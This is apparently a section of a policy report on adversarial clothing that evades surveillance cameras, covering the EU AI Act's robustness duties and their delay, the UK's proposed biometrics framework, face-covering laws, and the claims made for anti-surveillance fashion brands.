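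### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws to mention adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model fail. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

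These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, according to European Parliament Research's page *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Camera vendors therefore still have no official European test for resistance to adversarial patches.

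Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone worried about attacks on cameras could object to the delay for the opposite reason, because the duty to resist such attacks will take effect later.

The Act also treats the four uses differently. Annex III covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a street with a watchlist, but excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, as many access gates do. Alarms that detect people without identifying them and cameras that count crowds will usually fall outside the biometric category too. Article 15 may therefore not require systems to resist adversarial clothing at the sites where failing to detect a person matters most, although a contract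 or an insurer can still require it.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. This protects people from false matches but, like any review of alerts, does not catch people the system misses. Since February 2025, separate rules have prohibited police from using this identification live in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

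### British plans

Britain has no single law on facial recognition. Police rely on general policing powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law, a mixture the Home Office describes as a patchwork. The Home Office consulted on a new framework from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its plans on 4 November 2026.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a new independent oversight body to take over the work of existing ones. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police would get a legal code of practice, and businesses such as shops would get a separate one.

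The proposed facial recognition framework is not yet law. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Police Reform Bill would introduce it in England and Wales. The commissioner who oversees biometrics and surveillance cameras supports the framework but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

The Home Office promises rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. Its announcement does not promise similar tests of whether people can deliberately evade the software. The two kinds of test could share volunteers and cameras, since both measure how often the software recognises different people under realistic conditions.

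### Face coverings

Laws on face coverings limit the simplest way to avoid a face matcher. In England and Wales, a senior officer can authorise police to order people in a given area to remove anything they wear mainly to hide their identity, and refusing is an offence. France and Switzerland go further and ban most face coverings in public, with exceptions for health and other reasons. Germany's federal law on assemblies prohibits demonstrators from making themselves up to prevent identification, which could include face paint in a computed pattern.

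These rules target hidden faces, so a patterned jumper that leaves the face visible would not normally break them. But covering the face can lead to police action even where no general ban exists. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* describes a man in London who covered his face to avoid a scan. Officers surrounded him and fined him for disturbing public order.

### Security threat or privacy measure

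The same technique for evading cameras can protect a commuter from strangers online or a thief from arrest, so a site owner may see the person hiding as the threat while a passer-by sees the camera as the threat. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* points out that some street cameras stream pedestrians live on the internet without their consent, and that poorly protected servers can leak stored footage.

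Many people are uneasy about face recognition. Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* cites a British poll in which about 60% of respondents saw the technology as another step towards a surveillance society. It also cites studies in which some systems misidentified Black and Asian people more often than white people. This gives Black and Asian people another reason to avoid a scan, because a false match can lead to a police stop. Civil liberties groups call live facial recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

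Supporters of the technology respond that police have used it to find people wanted for rape and kidnapping, and that a human officer makes the final decision. These points partly address the complaint about false matches, but not the objection that a watchlist camera scans thousands of people who aren't suspected of anything.

Several small companies now sell clothes to people who share this objection. The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* covers five clothing brands, including the Italian studio Cap_able, and a maker of glasses that block or reflect infrared light. The crowdfunded brand noRecognition entered the market in 2026. The surveillance industry is far larger. The Mozilla Foundation cites a forecast that AI video surveillance will grow from $3.9 billion in 2024 to $12.46 billion in 2030.

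People who buy adversarial clothing for anonymity could end up with a pattern that works only against body detectors. In 2023, Biometric Update reported on a company's videos of face recognition working on people wearing Cap_able clothes. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such clothes are "mostly security theater" and sees no reason to trust them without serious testing.

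A pattern that works today may stop working after an update. Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, acknowledges this in The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*, but says the buyer will still have a beautiful garment "with a deep meaning". The article gives the price of a sweater as $450. That may be worthwhile for someone who wears it as a protest, but not for someone who could face arrest or violence if identified.

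Designers and researchers have also tried disguises on live systems. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) concludes from such tests that digital attacks work well but don't capture the complexity of live face recognition.

Camera footage doesn't show why someone is wearing an adversarial pattern. On a shopping street, most people in such clothes are probably making a statement, protecting their privacy or wearing something they like. If staff stopped everyone a patch finder flagged, they would mostly stop people who had done nothing wrong, and would confirm the fears that led some of them to buy the clothes. A better response is to check whether the system still detects the person and to save the case for testing, if the law allows it.

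Operators can also give people less reason to evade recognition. A shop that only wants to count its customers doesn't need to identify them by their faces or keep the video for months. If it does neither and tells people so, fewer customers have a reason to hide, and a leak or a false match can do less harm.
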